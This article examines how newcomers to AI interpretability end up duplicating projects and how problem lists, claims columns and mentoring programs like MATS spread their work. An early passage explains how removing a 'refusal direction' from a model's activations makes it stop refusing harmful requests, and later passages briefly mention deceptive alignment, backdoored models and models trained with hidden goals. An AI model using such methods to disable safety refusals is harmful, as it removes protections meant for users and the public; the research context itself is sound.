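# How newcomers to AI interpretability avoid duplicating each other's projects

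## Why newcomers to interpretability choose the same questions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internals. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, computes its answers with billions of numbers, which a training process adjusted until the model predicted text well. An engineer who reads those numbers directly learns almost nothing about why the model answers one request and refuses another, so interpretability researchers look for structure in them that a person can understand.

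Much interpretability research needs little equipment, and many people enter the field through a short project, which they do alone, as students, or in a mentoring program. These newcomers tend to read the same tutorials, problem lists and recent papers, so many of them choose the same few questions. Researchers and program organisers have tried remedies such as publishing lists of open problems, planning who does which project within a cohort, checking the literature, posting public notes about work in progress, and sharing chat channels. Any of these can spread newcomers across more questions, but it can also lead them to the same ones.

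### What a newcomer's project looks like

Most newcomers enter through one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability. Its traditional method is reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description.

Refusal is a good small example. Chat models decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. To find what inside a model causes the refusal, a newcomer can download a small open model, give it harmful and harmless requests, and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each request. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a list of numbers that researchers call a direction. The newcomer then removes that direction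 from the activations while the model runs. If the model stops refusing, the direction is part of the cause. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported this result in 2024. Repeating the experiment on another model is easy because the newcomer can reuse the original requests.

In that project the researcher decided in advance which contrast to look for, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require. Researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. An SAE is a small second network that rebuilds each of the model's activations by adding up a handful of components, each a direction from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many components.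 If all goes well, one component is active on mentions of cake, say, and on little else, and a researcher can name it by reading the texts that activate it. Several groups have released trained SAEs for popular open models, so a newcomer can use one without the expense of training it.

### The usual route into the field

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about fifty junior researchers, described a typical route into the field in September 2025. The newcomer spends at most a month on basics: coding a small language model from scratch, learning a few core techniques, working through tutorials and skimming papers. The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the newcomer works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going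 very well. Eventually one sprint grows into a longer project, often with a mentor's help and sometimes inside a program such as MATS or SPAR.

Interpretability research on small models suits people working alone because it gives quick feedback. A simple experiment finishes within minutes on a rented graphics card, and a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon. People without a lab can't get such quick feedback from research that involves training large models.

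The same route narrows the choice of questions. Nanda ranks research skills by how long a learner waits for feedback, which is minutes or hours for writing and running an experiment and months for coming up with good ideas. He therefore tells beginners to extend a published paper or take a problem from a mentor rather than wait for ideas of their own. This is sensible advice for one person, but when hundreds of people follow it, they draw their ideas from the same few papers and mentors and test them on the models that already have convenient tools. Nanda himself suggested seven first projects and listed the refusal experiment first.

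### Three kinds of overlap

Two people working on similar things may be in quite different situations, and the remedies differ too.

**Accidental duplication** is answering a question without knowing that someone else has answered it or is working on it. This happens easily when results are published where few people notice them. In the comments under a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one commenter recalled a 2023 MATS project that compared several ways of finding directions in a model, including the subtraction of averages described above. The project found that subtraction worked well both for classifying text and for changing the model's behaviour, but the results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. Anyone who later ran the same comparison without having seen that figure duplicated it by accident.

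**Deliberate replication** means repeating known work to check it or learn from it. A newcomer who reruns the refusal experiment on a newer model knows the original exists and intends the overlap. Nanda explicitly exempts this kind of replication when he warns against reinventing old results.

**Clustering** is when many people work on a few related questions, whether or not any two projects are the same. Around the start of 2025, several groups asked whether SAEs were useful for practical tasks. The Google DeepMind team studied probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text, as did Kantamneni and Engels (2025). Other groups tried using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its output. These projects used different tasks and data, and their results supported one another. The DeepMind team called its own probing results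 disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction, and it gave weight to the parallel failures elsewhere.

In principle, better information solves accidental duplication, since people who learn that a question has been answered can stop working on it. It does much less to reduce clustering. People may know how many others are working on SAEs and still choose SAEs because the tools are ready or a mentor likes the topic.

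### How much overlap chance alone produces

A short calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose N people each pick one question at random from M questions. The chance that a particular person misses a particular question is 1 − 1/M, and the chance that all N people miss it is (1 − 1/M)^N. Somebody therefore takes it up with probability 1 − (1 − 1/M)^N. Adding this over all M questions gives the expected number that at least one person takes up:

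M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

If 40 people each choose at random from 200 questions, the length of the field's best-known list of open problems, they cover about 36 different questions, and only about four projects go to a question that is already taken. If they all choose from the same 20 questions, they cover about 17, and about 23 projects go to a question that is already taken. The table also shows the effect of doubling the number of people.

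| People | Questions they choose among | Questions someone takes up | Chance that a given person shares a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 80 | 200 | 66 | 33% |
| 40 | 20 | 17 | 86% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 98% |

Doubling the number of people from 40 to 80 means 30 more questions get studied if they choose among 200, but only two or three more if they choose among 20. Forty people choosing among 20 questions also duplicate each other far more than 80 choosing among 200. A field that wants less overlap therefore has more to gain from widening the set of questions people consider than from admitting fewer people.

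Not everyone needs to leave the 20 popular questions. If 20 of the 40 people stay with them and the other 20 choose among the remaining 180, the group works on about 32 different questions, which recovers most of the drop from 36.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that each person picks exactly one question, every question is equally likely to be picked, and nobody sees what the others have picked. It also assumes that the questions are fully separate and that a second project on a question adds nothing. Real choices are uneven even within a popular set, which makes overlap worse than the formula predicts. People who can see each other's choices can do better than chance. A second project may also catch an error in the first, in which case it isn't surplus. The figures of 40 and 20 are illustrative and don't come from a survey of newcomers.

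In the same model, even when 40 people are each equally likely to choose any of 200 questions, the chance that at least two of them choose the same one is above 98 percent. We should therefore expect stories about two newcomers who discovered that they had done the same project, whether the field is well spread or crowded. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting the projects on each question.

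### Fads and the lag in what newcomers read

The calculation takes the popular set of questions as given. Nanda explained in September 2025 why newcomers in particular get caught in fads. He described a fad as a line of research that becomes very popular for a year or so, makes some progress and uncovers many limitations before the field moves on. Newcomers catching up through the literature find a large body of work that looks active, and may not realise that the researchers who wrote it now work on other things. Nanda wrote that he often saw newcomers working on topics he no longer thought productive.

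He gave two older examples. One was the study of tiny models trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition, which he had worked on himself. He argued that the field had learned that such models can sometimes be understood, and he doubted that deeper findings about them would apply to real models. The other was circuit analysis that alters individual components of a model to find the small set responsible for a task. Finding such a circuit was impressive at first, but it seldom led to further findings, and after so many papers, one more circuit was no longer a contribution in itself.

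His latest example, which he acknowledged was more controversial, was incremental work on SAEs. He meant small refinements of the SAE design, first demonstrations that SAEs can do a particular thing, and projects that pick a task and test how an SAE performs on it. He included some of his own papers. He thought such work had made sense while SAEs might still have transformed the field and each paper taught people something new, but that this time had passed.

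The exceptions he made were broad:

- Substantially different ways of breaking activations into components, and changes aimed at a known conceptual flaw in SAEs, remained worth pursuing.
- So did attribution graphs, a newer technique that traces how interpretable components inside a model combine to produce an output.
- SAEs were still a reasonable tool inside a larger investigation, especially when the researcher does not know what to look for.
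- People doing their first throwaway projects had no need to worry about fads at all.

Some of the evidence for his view came from his own team's post, the one Marks commented on. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to one of Google's open models, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, phrasings designed to trick a model into complying. It then tested the probes on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. A plain probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Probes restricted to a few SAE components did well on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data, though the gap was small once they could use five or more components. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to hold up better on unfamiliar data because they would have less room to learn accidental patterns. The team speculated that the field was "somewhat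 over invested in SAEs".

A newcomer would have had trouble predicting this from the literature Kantamneni and Engels described. Each paper they cited as showing that SAEs help on a practical task studied a single example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. Published negative results were surprisingly rare. If failures mostly stay in private notes, published papers make a line of work look more open than it is, and the next newcomer has no way to tell.

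Marks disputed what the probing experiment had shown. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the result reflected the limits of interpretability in that setting more than the limits of SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that probing was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind. He also cited failures on other tasks, known technical defects of SAEs, and the difficulty of finding good uses for them.

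In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (posting as agarriga) called the turn away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) an overcorrection. He conceded that SAEs had not helped in his own research and still explained only about 80 percent of the variance in the activations they were meant to reconstruct. But he considered them the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and wanted more engineering effort put into them.

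He did not dispute that SAE research had become crowded. He attributed much of the crowding to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people Nanda was mentoring. He also mentioned Anthropic's brief release of a model that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one SAE component. His account fits Nanda's early 2025 notice to applicants, in which Nanda wrote that he had been predominantly interested in SAE projects in previous rounds. The disagreement is over how much remains to be learned from SAEs. The number of people working on them doesn't settle that, because too many could be doing the same easy work while too few attempt the hard part.

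The starting points have kept changing since. Smith, Nanda and six colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems that bear directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term project of decomposing whole models to work likely to help within 6 to 18 months.

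Even the premise behind SAEs is under challenge. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The best-known evidence came from an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers can study neurons directly, and newcomers who learned from the tutorials of 2024 will have started with a tool for a problem these models don't have.

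Warning people about a fad can also create a new one. Alongside his criticisms, Nanda listed research directions he found exciting, including the study of models that reason at length before answering and models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Newcomers who take his advice to leave a crowded topic all find the same short list of alternatives.

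## Publishing and maintaining a list of open problems

Experienced researchers usually have more ideas than they have time to pursue, and some publish the rest as a list of open research questions that anyone may take up. Such a list gives newcomers more questions to choose from than the latest papers do. If someone keeps it up to date, it can also show which questions other people have already taken.

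In December 2022, Nanda published the best-known list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, as a series of posts covering nine areas of the field. The problems were scattered through long posts, so in 2023 Jay Bailey collected them in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. He mainly wanted to let people scan the problems and sort them by difficulty, but he also wanted to help them find collaborators and avoid duplicating work.

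Kunvar, another volunteer, later copied the table to Coda, a web tool with filters. Despite the title, Kunvar's copy has 339 numbered rows, partly because some questions take up several rows. For example, four rows are about how models with three or four layers differ from models with two.

### Choosing the questions

Most of Nanda's problems are narrow enough for a beginner to know when the project is finished. One is to work out how a small model sorts a list of numbers, and another is to find what makes a language model close a bracket in computer code. Narrow problems suit a list that records who is doing what, because two people can tell from one line whether they are planning the same project. But two people who pick the same narrow problem will probably do nearly identical work.

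Four of the first 98 rows in Bailey's spreadsheet are open invitations to find an interesting behaviour and explain it. By September 2025, nobody had entered anything under any of them.

In 2025 the team that discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, published ideas for follow-up work. The team decided not to track who was working on what, because it expected separate groups to take such open-ended questions in different directions. That is a fair response to accidental duplication, but it doesn't address clustering. The team also planned to try some of the ideas itself and didn't yet know which, so a newcomer who chose one might have been competing with the people who knew the subject best.

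Rows in long lists of narrow questions also overlap. Two rows in the section on algorithmic tasks describe almost the same experiment. In both, the researcher trains a small model to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", then compares its mechanism with the known one in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model. Two people could claim different rows and do the same project. Finished work can also belong to more than one row, and one explanation of how a small model adds numbers appears under two separate questions.

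Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published more than 45 project ideas in July 2024. Its interpretability team had finished several projects and had more ideas for its next ones than it could pursue. The team warned that some ideas were vague and that not every member considered every idea a high priority. It named the person who had thought of each idea and invited readers to get in touch. Unlike a spreadsheet, this lets a newcomer talk to someone who may know who else has asked about the idea, but that information stays private unless somebody writes it down.

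### Rating difficulty

Nanda's problems are rated from A, the easiest, to D, and some have a range such as B to C. Bailey expected sorting by difficulty to be the most common use of the spreadsheet and put instructions for it at the top.

Difficulty ratings help beginners avoid spending a month on a problem that even an expert couldn't solve, but they also steer people toward the same questions. If 40 newcomers sort a list of 339 questions by difficulty, they all see the same few at the top, and choosing from such a small set makes duplication likely again. About a fifth of the questions in Kunvar's copy are rated A. Some of these ratings are less certain than they look, because the copy replaced ranges with single letters, so questions that Bailey's sheet rated A to C became A.

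A list keeper could reduce this effect by showing easy questions in random order or by putting those without entries first. The questions beginners see first would be just as easy.

### Recording finished work and claims

Each row of Bailey's sheet has two columns for other people's work. "Existing Work" holds finished posts, papers and other documents. "Currently Working On" holds public notes that a named person is working on a listed question. Bailey intended it for drafts, early ideas and people who wanted to work on a problem but had produced nothing yet. He asked them to add a date so that readers could tell whether their interest was from yesterday or two years ago. People added entries by commenting on the sheet, and Bailey then approved them. Readers could see a comment before he approved it, so slow approval did little harm.

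How much a claims column helps depends on how many people use it. Take the earlier example of 40 people choosing at random from 200 questions, where about four projects go to a question that is already taken. Suppose the 40 now choose one after another and avoid every question with a visible claim. When k questions are taken and a share v of them have claims, the next person sees 200 − vk questions that look free, of which (1 − v)k are in fact taken. The chance of a collision is therefore about

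(1 − v)k / (200 − vk)

If everyone posts a claim, no two people collide by working on the same problem. If half do, the expected number of collisions among the 40 people is about two, half as many as with no claims. A claims column that only one newcomer in ten uses would prevent very few collisions.

The number of posted claims is small, though nobody has measured what share of newcomers posted them. The first 98 rows of Bailey's spreadsheet, the field's most prominent list, contain 16 dated claims made between April 2023 and May 2025, or about one every seven weeks. Hundreds of people were trying to enter the field at the time.

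Copying the list split the record of claims between two tables. Of those 98 rows, 17 have a claim in Bailey's sheet, including one without a date. Only four of these claims also appear in Kunvar's copy, which has three others that Bailey's sheet lacks. One question is whether a model trained on several arithmetic tasks learns the same mechanisms as models trained on each task separately. One person claimed it in Bailey's sheet in November 2023, and another did so in Kunvar's copy in January 2024. A paper that may answer part of the question came out in February 2024. Both claimants had done what the list keepers asked, but neither would have seen the other's name without checking both tables.

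Kunvar added a useful "Help Wanted" column for people who had started on a problem and wanted collaborators or a mentor. Bailey's sheet has no such column, but three people wrote similar offers into their claims. These offers give a second newcomer interested in the same problem a reason to contact the first about working together instead of moving on.

### Which questions attracted entries

The table shows the state of the first 98 rows of Bailey's spreadsheet in September 2025. They cover three of the nine areas and the start of a fourth.

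| Difficulty | Questions | Finished work listed | Claim only | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easiest) | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 46 | 8 | 3 | 35 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A range, such as B to C | 19 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| All | 98 | 19 | 9 | 70 |

In this part of the list, 11 of the 13 questions rated A, the easiest, have an entry, compared with 11 of the 46 rated B. Most beginners would look at the A questions first, and only two of those were untouched, although many questions remained elsewhere on the list.

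Difficulty only partly explains which questions newcomers choose. The opening section, on toy language models (very small models trained for study), has 23 questions and only one entry, a claim from May 2025. This is partly because none of its questions has a plain A rating. But 16 are rated B and none of those has an entry, while 11 of the other 30 B questions do. If the 11 entries had been spread at random among all 46 B questions, the chance of none landing in the toy-model section would be about 0.4%. This calculation treats the entries as independent, which isn't quite true because one person may take several related questions. Even so, newcomers appear to have passed over the section for some reason besides its ratings. They may have preferred larger models, or found it harder to know when they had fully reverse engineered a neuron than when they had explained how a model sorts a list.

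These 98 rows are probably the busiest part of the list, so the share with entries shouldn't be applied to the rest. Kunvar's copy has all the rows, and 11 of its 12 dated claims are in the first 106. Five of the 12 are Kunvar's own. The sections on training dynamics, research tools, image models and the features that language models learn make up more than half of the list and have no claims. People may have stopped reading before they reached those sections.

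An earlier count comes from a play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved* (2023). When it opened on 20 July 2023, 12 problems on the whole list had existing work. Two years later, 19 problems in the first 98 rows alone had existing work, so people kept adding results long after the list came out. At one point, traders expected 23 percent of the problems to have existing work by the start of 2025.

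At least five of the 19 entries come with a qualification, so it is too generous to call listed work a solution, as the market's title does. One entry is a student project that one person called a partial solution, another links to a preliminary hackathon result, and a third refers to a post that deals with the question only conceptually. A newcomer who skips every row with something in the "Existing Work" column will miss questions that are still partly open.

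### Claims that outlast the work

Nine of the 98 questions have a claim but no finished work. By September 2025, six of those claims were more than a year old, including three that were more than two years old, and another had no date. One of the oldest claims links to a code repository, so its author had at least started. Another claimant noted from the start that the investigation wasn't very deep.

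Some of these people may have finished and never reported it, but most of them probably stopped, as newcomers are supposed to do when a project isn't going well. If they follow Nanda's advice to work in short sprints, most claims should be out of date within a month, but people who drop a project have little reason to delete their line in the spreadsheet.

If someone claims a problem and then abandons it, a good question stays unstudied as long as readers respect the claim. If readers learn to ignore old claims, they may also ignore one that is still active. Bailey asked people to date their claims, which lets readers judge whether a claim is still active, but two people used formats such as "5/7/23", which could mean May or July.

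An expiry rule would be better than leaving readers to judge whether someone is still working on a claimed problem. The list's maintainer could mark any claim as lapsed after two months unless the claimant renewed it, and could allow longer for work with a known timetable, such as the bachelor's thesis that one claimant mentioned in May 2024. Renewal takes a minute, and a spreadsheet script could email reminders to the many claimants who left an address.

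Eight other questions have both finished work and a claim, and for at least four of them, the work and the claim came from different people. In April 2025, somebody claimed the question of how a model adds and subtracts five-digit numbers. The explanation of addition listed beside it is dated 18 months earlier. This may not have been duplication, since the claimant may have wanted to study subtraction, repeat the work as practice, or check it. The entry gives only a name, a date and an address. With one more line on what the claimant planned to add, the next reader would have known whether anything was left to do.

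### What a blank row means

Seventy of the 98 questions have no entry in Bailey's spreadsheet, which means only that nobody reported anything there. One is whether there is a general pattern to backup components, which take over when a researcher disables the part of a model that normally does a job. Somebody claimed that question in Kunvar's copy of the spreadsheet in July 2023.

Another blank row is for the question of what certain components of GPT-2 Small do outside the sentence-completion task in which researchers first found them. These components, called negative name movers, lower the probability of the correct name. In October 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues, including Nanda, published a detailed answer for one of them. They found that it generally lowers the probability of words that the model would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. Nearly two years later the row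 was still blank, even though Nanda wrote the list. Results from people who have never heard of the spreadsheet are even less likely to be recorded in it.

A list of open problems can already be out of date when it is published. Apollo Research's list suggested training SAEs on a small image model such as InceptionV1 and studying it in depth. A reader replied that they had recently trained SAEs on all of that model's layers and written a paper on some of the findings. Another idea was to test whether an SAE trains better if its encoder and decoder start as transposes of each other. A researcher replied that it trains much better, and pointed to an appendix of a published paper. The same researcher also quickly checked whether SAEs learn pairs of components that point in opposite directions. In an SAE with 256,000 components trained on GPT-4, only 286 had a near-opposite.

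Specialists who would not have browsed a beginner's spreadsheet replied to the published list, and their replies saved newcomers from several redundant projects. Publishing a list where experts will read and correct it may be the easiest way to find out whether its ideas have already been tried. The corrections help later readers only if someone moves them from the comments into the list, next to the ideas they concern.

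Researchers also used comments to claim projects. One wrote that someone they were mentoring in MATS would probably, within a month or two, test a toy model of feature splitting, in which one SAE component breaks into several narrower ones as the SAE grows. Apollo had noted beside another idea that a project in a different research program was already trying one approach.

### How lists go out of date

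Apollo Research wrote its list partly because Nanda's was a year and a half old. The team called the older list very useful for people entering the field, but thought many of its questions were no longer at the frontier. Nanda agreed, and on 19 July 2024 he added a notice to his posts. He wrote that he no longer recommended the list "as a reliable source of problems worth working on" and noted, for example, that it didn't discuss SAEs at all. He hoped to write a second version one day.

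Nanda's notice was on a different page from Bailey's spreadsheet, and it didn't reach everyone who used the list. The spreadsheet still had no such warning at the top in September 2025. Five of its 16 dated claims were made after the notice, the last of them ten months later, by people who had followed the instructions.

The newer list aged just as quickly. Its section on SAEs and transcoders, a related tool that imitates what a layer of a model does, has 23 ideas, about half the list. Several propose refinements to training, such as a better penalty or a more efficient starting point. In 2024 Nanda had given the absence of SAEs as a reason to distrust his own list, but fourteen months after Apollo published the newer one, he was warning newcomers that small refinements to SAEs had become a fad. He would presumably still have approved of some of the other ideas, since a few address conceptual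 problems, such as whether the components of a large SAE are real parts of the model or composites.

Broader questions stay relevant for longer. A January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues from more than a dozen organisations described problems facing the whole field: improving methods, applying them to particular goals, and dealing with the social and technical difficulties around the research. A question such as how best to break a network into parts won't be out of date in a year, but it is far too large for one newcomer to claim, and two people who both say they are working on it still won't know whether their projects overlap. Narrower questions are easier to coordinate on, but a list of them needs more maintenance.

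Even broad agendas depend on what large teams think is urgent. Nanda and Jack Lindsey both co-wrote the review, and within two years both of their teams had changed direction. Lindsey's reasons had little to do with whether the old questions had been answered. New models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output will miss more of what it is doing. Models have also misbehaved in real incidents, and somebody has to work out why. Anthropic's team now focuses on monitoring misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise.

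A question about decomposing a model into components can remain unanswered while the people who proposed it lose interest. A list keeper who records only finished work would miss this change. Newcomers need to know about it because those people are the most likely mentors and readers.

The keeper needn't delete every question a large lab has abandoned. Smith and colleagues chose the DeepMind team's new problems partly by comparative advantage, meaning what that team could do better than others. A student with one rented graphics card has different advantages from a lab with its own frontier models, and may be well placed to finish something the lab has left. A dated note such as "the team that proposed this stopped working on it in December 2025" would let each reader decide whether to take up the question.

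### Retiring entries

A different list shows what happens to entries when nobody maintains them. In 2022 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published 26 ideas for conceptual projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2026 another researcher reviewed each one, noting which had been done and which still seemed worth doing. Most of the empirical projects were finished, while most of the conceptual ones were still open. The review was written quickly and reflects one person's knowledge of the literature, but it identifies several reasons an entry may no longer be worth pursuing.

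Researchers had completed some of the projects since 2022. For example, Ngo had asked for a paper setting up toy examples of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping different goals, and later work on deliberately backdoored models did roughly that. Other projects had largely been done before Ngo listed them. He wanted a mathematical comparison of two ways of training an agent, but the reviewer pointed out that robotics researchers had already written extensively about it. Still others had never been done and no longer mattered. One was an estimate of how much training might indirectly push models towards real-world goals, which became unnecessary once companies began training models directly to act in the world.

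If a table of open problems has only one status column, for finished work, problems overtaken by later work stay blank and look like opportunities. So do problems that other fields had already answered, which are a particular risk for newcomers, who are least likely to know the neighbouring literature.

The review also shows that a problem marked "done" may need to be reopened. Ngo had proposed investigating how far individual neurons represent human concepts. The reviewer considered this settled because interpretability research had concluded that most concepts are spread across many neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis from October 2026 is that this spreading is largely a product of how older models were designed. If that is right, the question is open again.

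The keeper of a list should label answered questions rather than delete them. Otherwise, someone will think of a deleted question again and find no trace of the answer. Answered A questions also make good exercises, because beginners can compare their results with the finished work listed beside the question. The A questions in Bailey's spreadsheet may now be more useful for practice than as research, and labeling them as practice would reduce accidental duplication while keeping them available to learners.

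One person can go through 26 ideas by hand, but going through 339 every year is much more work. Volunteers also have less reason to do it as the list gets older and fewer people read it.

### A live database of who is working on what

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a regularly updated, visual database of AI safety research questions with the latest progress on each. A companion database would track how many people work on each proposed way of reducing AI risk and roughly how much time they spend on it. The author thought AI systems could do most of the upkeep by collecting and categorizing publications. The author also raised the objection that such a database might help people who oppose the AI safety community. Restricting access would limit that risk, but it would be awkward and might defeat the purpose.

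One review of AI safety research already does part of this. Its page on *Model diffing*, the study of what changes inside a model when developers train it further, names several of the researchers involved, links to their publications and estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 30 people work on the topic full time. Such estimates could help a newcomer compare how crowded two topics are before choosing one. But this estimate is rough and covers a whole research area, so a newcomer can't tell from it whether somebody is already doing a particular project.

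Automatic collection would help most with blank rows. An AI system could search for papers relevant to each of the 339 questions and propose entries for a person to approve, much as Bailey approved comments. It would have had a good chance of finding the negative name mover paper. It could also flag questions that several lists share, and notices like Nanda's that should appear on every copy.

The system would help much less with claims, because a project begun last week has usually left nothing public to collect. People would still have to report what they were working on, and the small number of claims in Bailey's sheet suggests that few would do so unless they got something in return. A mentoring program or funder could make an entry a condition of a place or grant. Otherwise, the entry would have to benefit the newcomer directly, for example through an introduction to others working on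 the same question or an automatic search for earlier work.

A live database could also cause crowding. If it ranked questions by how few people were working on them, everyone who used the ranking would see the same neglected question at the top, just as users of Bailey's sheet saw the same A questions. If people claimed questions promptly, each claim would move a question down the ranking and correct this. But if projects appeared in the database several months after they started, many people could choose the same question before the ranking changed. Showing each visitor a random selection of the neglected questions would avoid most of the problem.

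## Spreading projects across a mentoring cohort

A mentoring program has more control over who works on what than a list of open problems, whose readers each choose alone. The program's staff decide who the mentors are and how many people each one takes, and most mentors have a say in what those people study. These decisions can spread a cohort across many topics or concentrate it on the interests of a few mentors.

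MATS participants do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, under one or more mentors. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 participants, about twice as many participants as in winter 2023–24.

### Choosing mentors

MATS staff rarely pick research questions. MATS calls its system a "chain of trust," in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose participants, and participants often choose the specific project. Staff can therefore affect how many people study interpretability much more easily than they can stop two of them from studying the same question.

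The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 participants. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of their closing presentations and took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Staff had been trying to choose a varied set of mentors, so that some of the research would succeed even if other lines failed. They reasoned that the value of adding a mentor depends on what the mentors already chosen work on. They also worried that a lopsided cohort could accidentally skew the whole field, since the program had about 60 participants when there were about 500 technical researchers in AI safety.

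After that cohort, MATS decided to give mechanistic interpretability a smaller share. It wanted more projects on evaluations, which test what models can do and tend to do; on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check; and on control, which limits the harm a model could do if it worked against its developers.

A program can only balance its research areas this way if more mentors apply than it needs. For winter 2024–25, MATS expected to take 80 participants, but 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 participants between them. Twelve advisors rated the applicants out of ten, concentrating on their own fields. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, then chose among those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. Staff paid special attention to advisors who specialised in neglected areas.

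MATS used the middle band of ratings partly to offset possible biases in its sample of advisors. Filling the places strictly by rating would have made the cohort reflect the advisors' collective preferences. Outsiders can't easily judge how large those biases are. One commenter objected that general facts about the advisors' jobs were little use without their names, and MATS later named some of them.

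MATS accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor that winter than of those working on evaluations, oversight and control. But interpretability had a somewhat larger share of the participants than of the mentors. Cutting the number of mentors in a field doesn't cut its projects by the same proportion if the remaining mentors take larger groups.

### Allotting places

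MATS was short of money in winter 2023–24 and couldn't give mentors all the participants they wanted. Staff considered how much value one more participant would add with each mentor. An experienced mentor might get a fourth participant before a less experienced one got a first, but adding a new mentor's first participant could be worth more than adding an experienced mentor's eighth. This reasoning limits how much of a cohort ends up with one popular mentor.

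Late vacancies give staff another chance to adjust the cohort, because by then they know what it is missing. In winter 2024–25, some mentors took fewer people than staff had offered. According to MATS, staff gave some of the spare places to other mentors and brought in more mentors from the waiting list, partly based on whether they would add variety. The cohort still ended up with 77 participants instead of 80.

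Limiting the places on each project matters because demand is so uneven. In SPAR, a part-time, remote program, mentors publish their projects before anyone applies. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in fall 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. At AI Safety Camp, another program, one project was the first choice of 46 applicants. If 249 people took the same question from an open list, they could all start the same project. A mentor with a few places turns most of them away before they start, although rejected applicants can still try the idea alone.

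SPAR also puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less popular projects, and warns that their places can fill quickly once the badge draws attention. A public ranking of neglected questions would also attract a crowd to them, but a program limits crowding by capping the places on each project.

MATS has a similar imbalance. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applications to 46 streams in summer 2026. Lee Sharkey, first author of the January 2025 review of open problems, received the most, with 396. Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability methods on safety problems, received 333. Sharkey put five applicants on his ranked list of people to accept, and Conmy put seven on his. The application totals overstate the demand for any one mentor, because people applied to between eight and nine streams each on average.

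MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place joined their favourite stream, and 66, including those 40, joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream further down their list, and 18 joined one that wasn't on it, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Allocation therefore moved people between mentors. Whether it also moved them between topics is unknown, since someone's second choice may be another interpretability stream.

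The admissions score can pull the other way. For applicants to empirical streams, the summer 2026 formula was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding up the scores, MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A point of research skill therefore added 0.50 to the total for an applicant who had already worked on the topic, but only 0.30 for one from a distant field. Mentors have good reason to want people who can start quickly, but this weighting gives a newcomer whose first throwaway projects were in interpretability an advantage in getting an interpretability place over a chemist or economist who might have brought a different question.

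Interpretability mentors' choices fit this pattern. An increase of one standard deviation in the relevance-adjusted research score was associated with about 2.2 times the odds that an interpretability mentor would rank the applicant, compared with 1.3 times for control and oversight and 1.1 times for tests of dangerous capabilities. The score combines skill with relevance, so the effect of relevance alone is unknown, and only a few dozen applicants were ranked in each area. Mathematical skill was an even stronger predictor of being ranked by an interpretability mentor.

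### Reviewing research plans

In winter 2023–24, each participant submitted a research plan halfway through the ten-week research phase. Ten former participants graded the plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for describing the risk, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. None of these criteria specifically covered overlap with other people's work. A grader might still have noticed two matching plans, but by then both participants would have spent five weeks on them.

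MATS employs research managers, who meet most participants and mentors every week to discuss progress and obstacles. Previously, two people with the same mentor could have different support staff, which made common themes hard to spot. MATS changed this after a trial in which one manager met everyone in a mentor's group and sent the mentor weekly reports.

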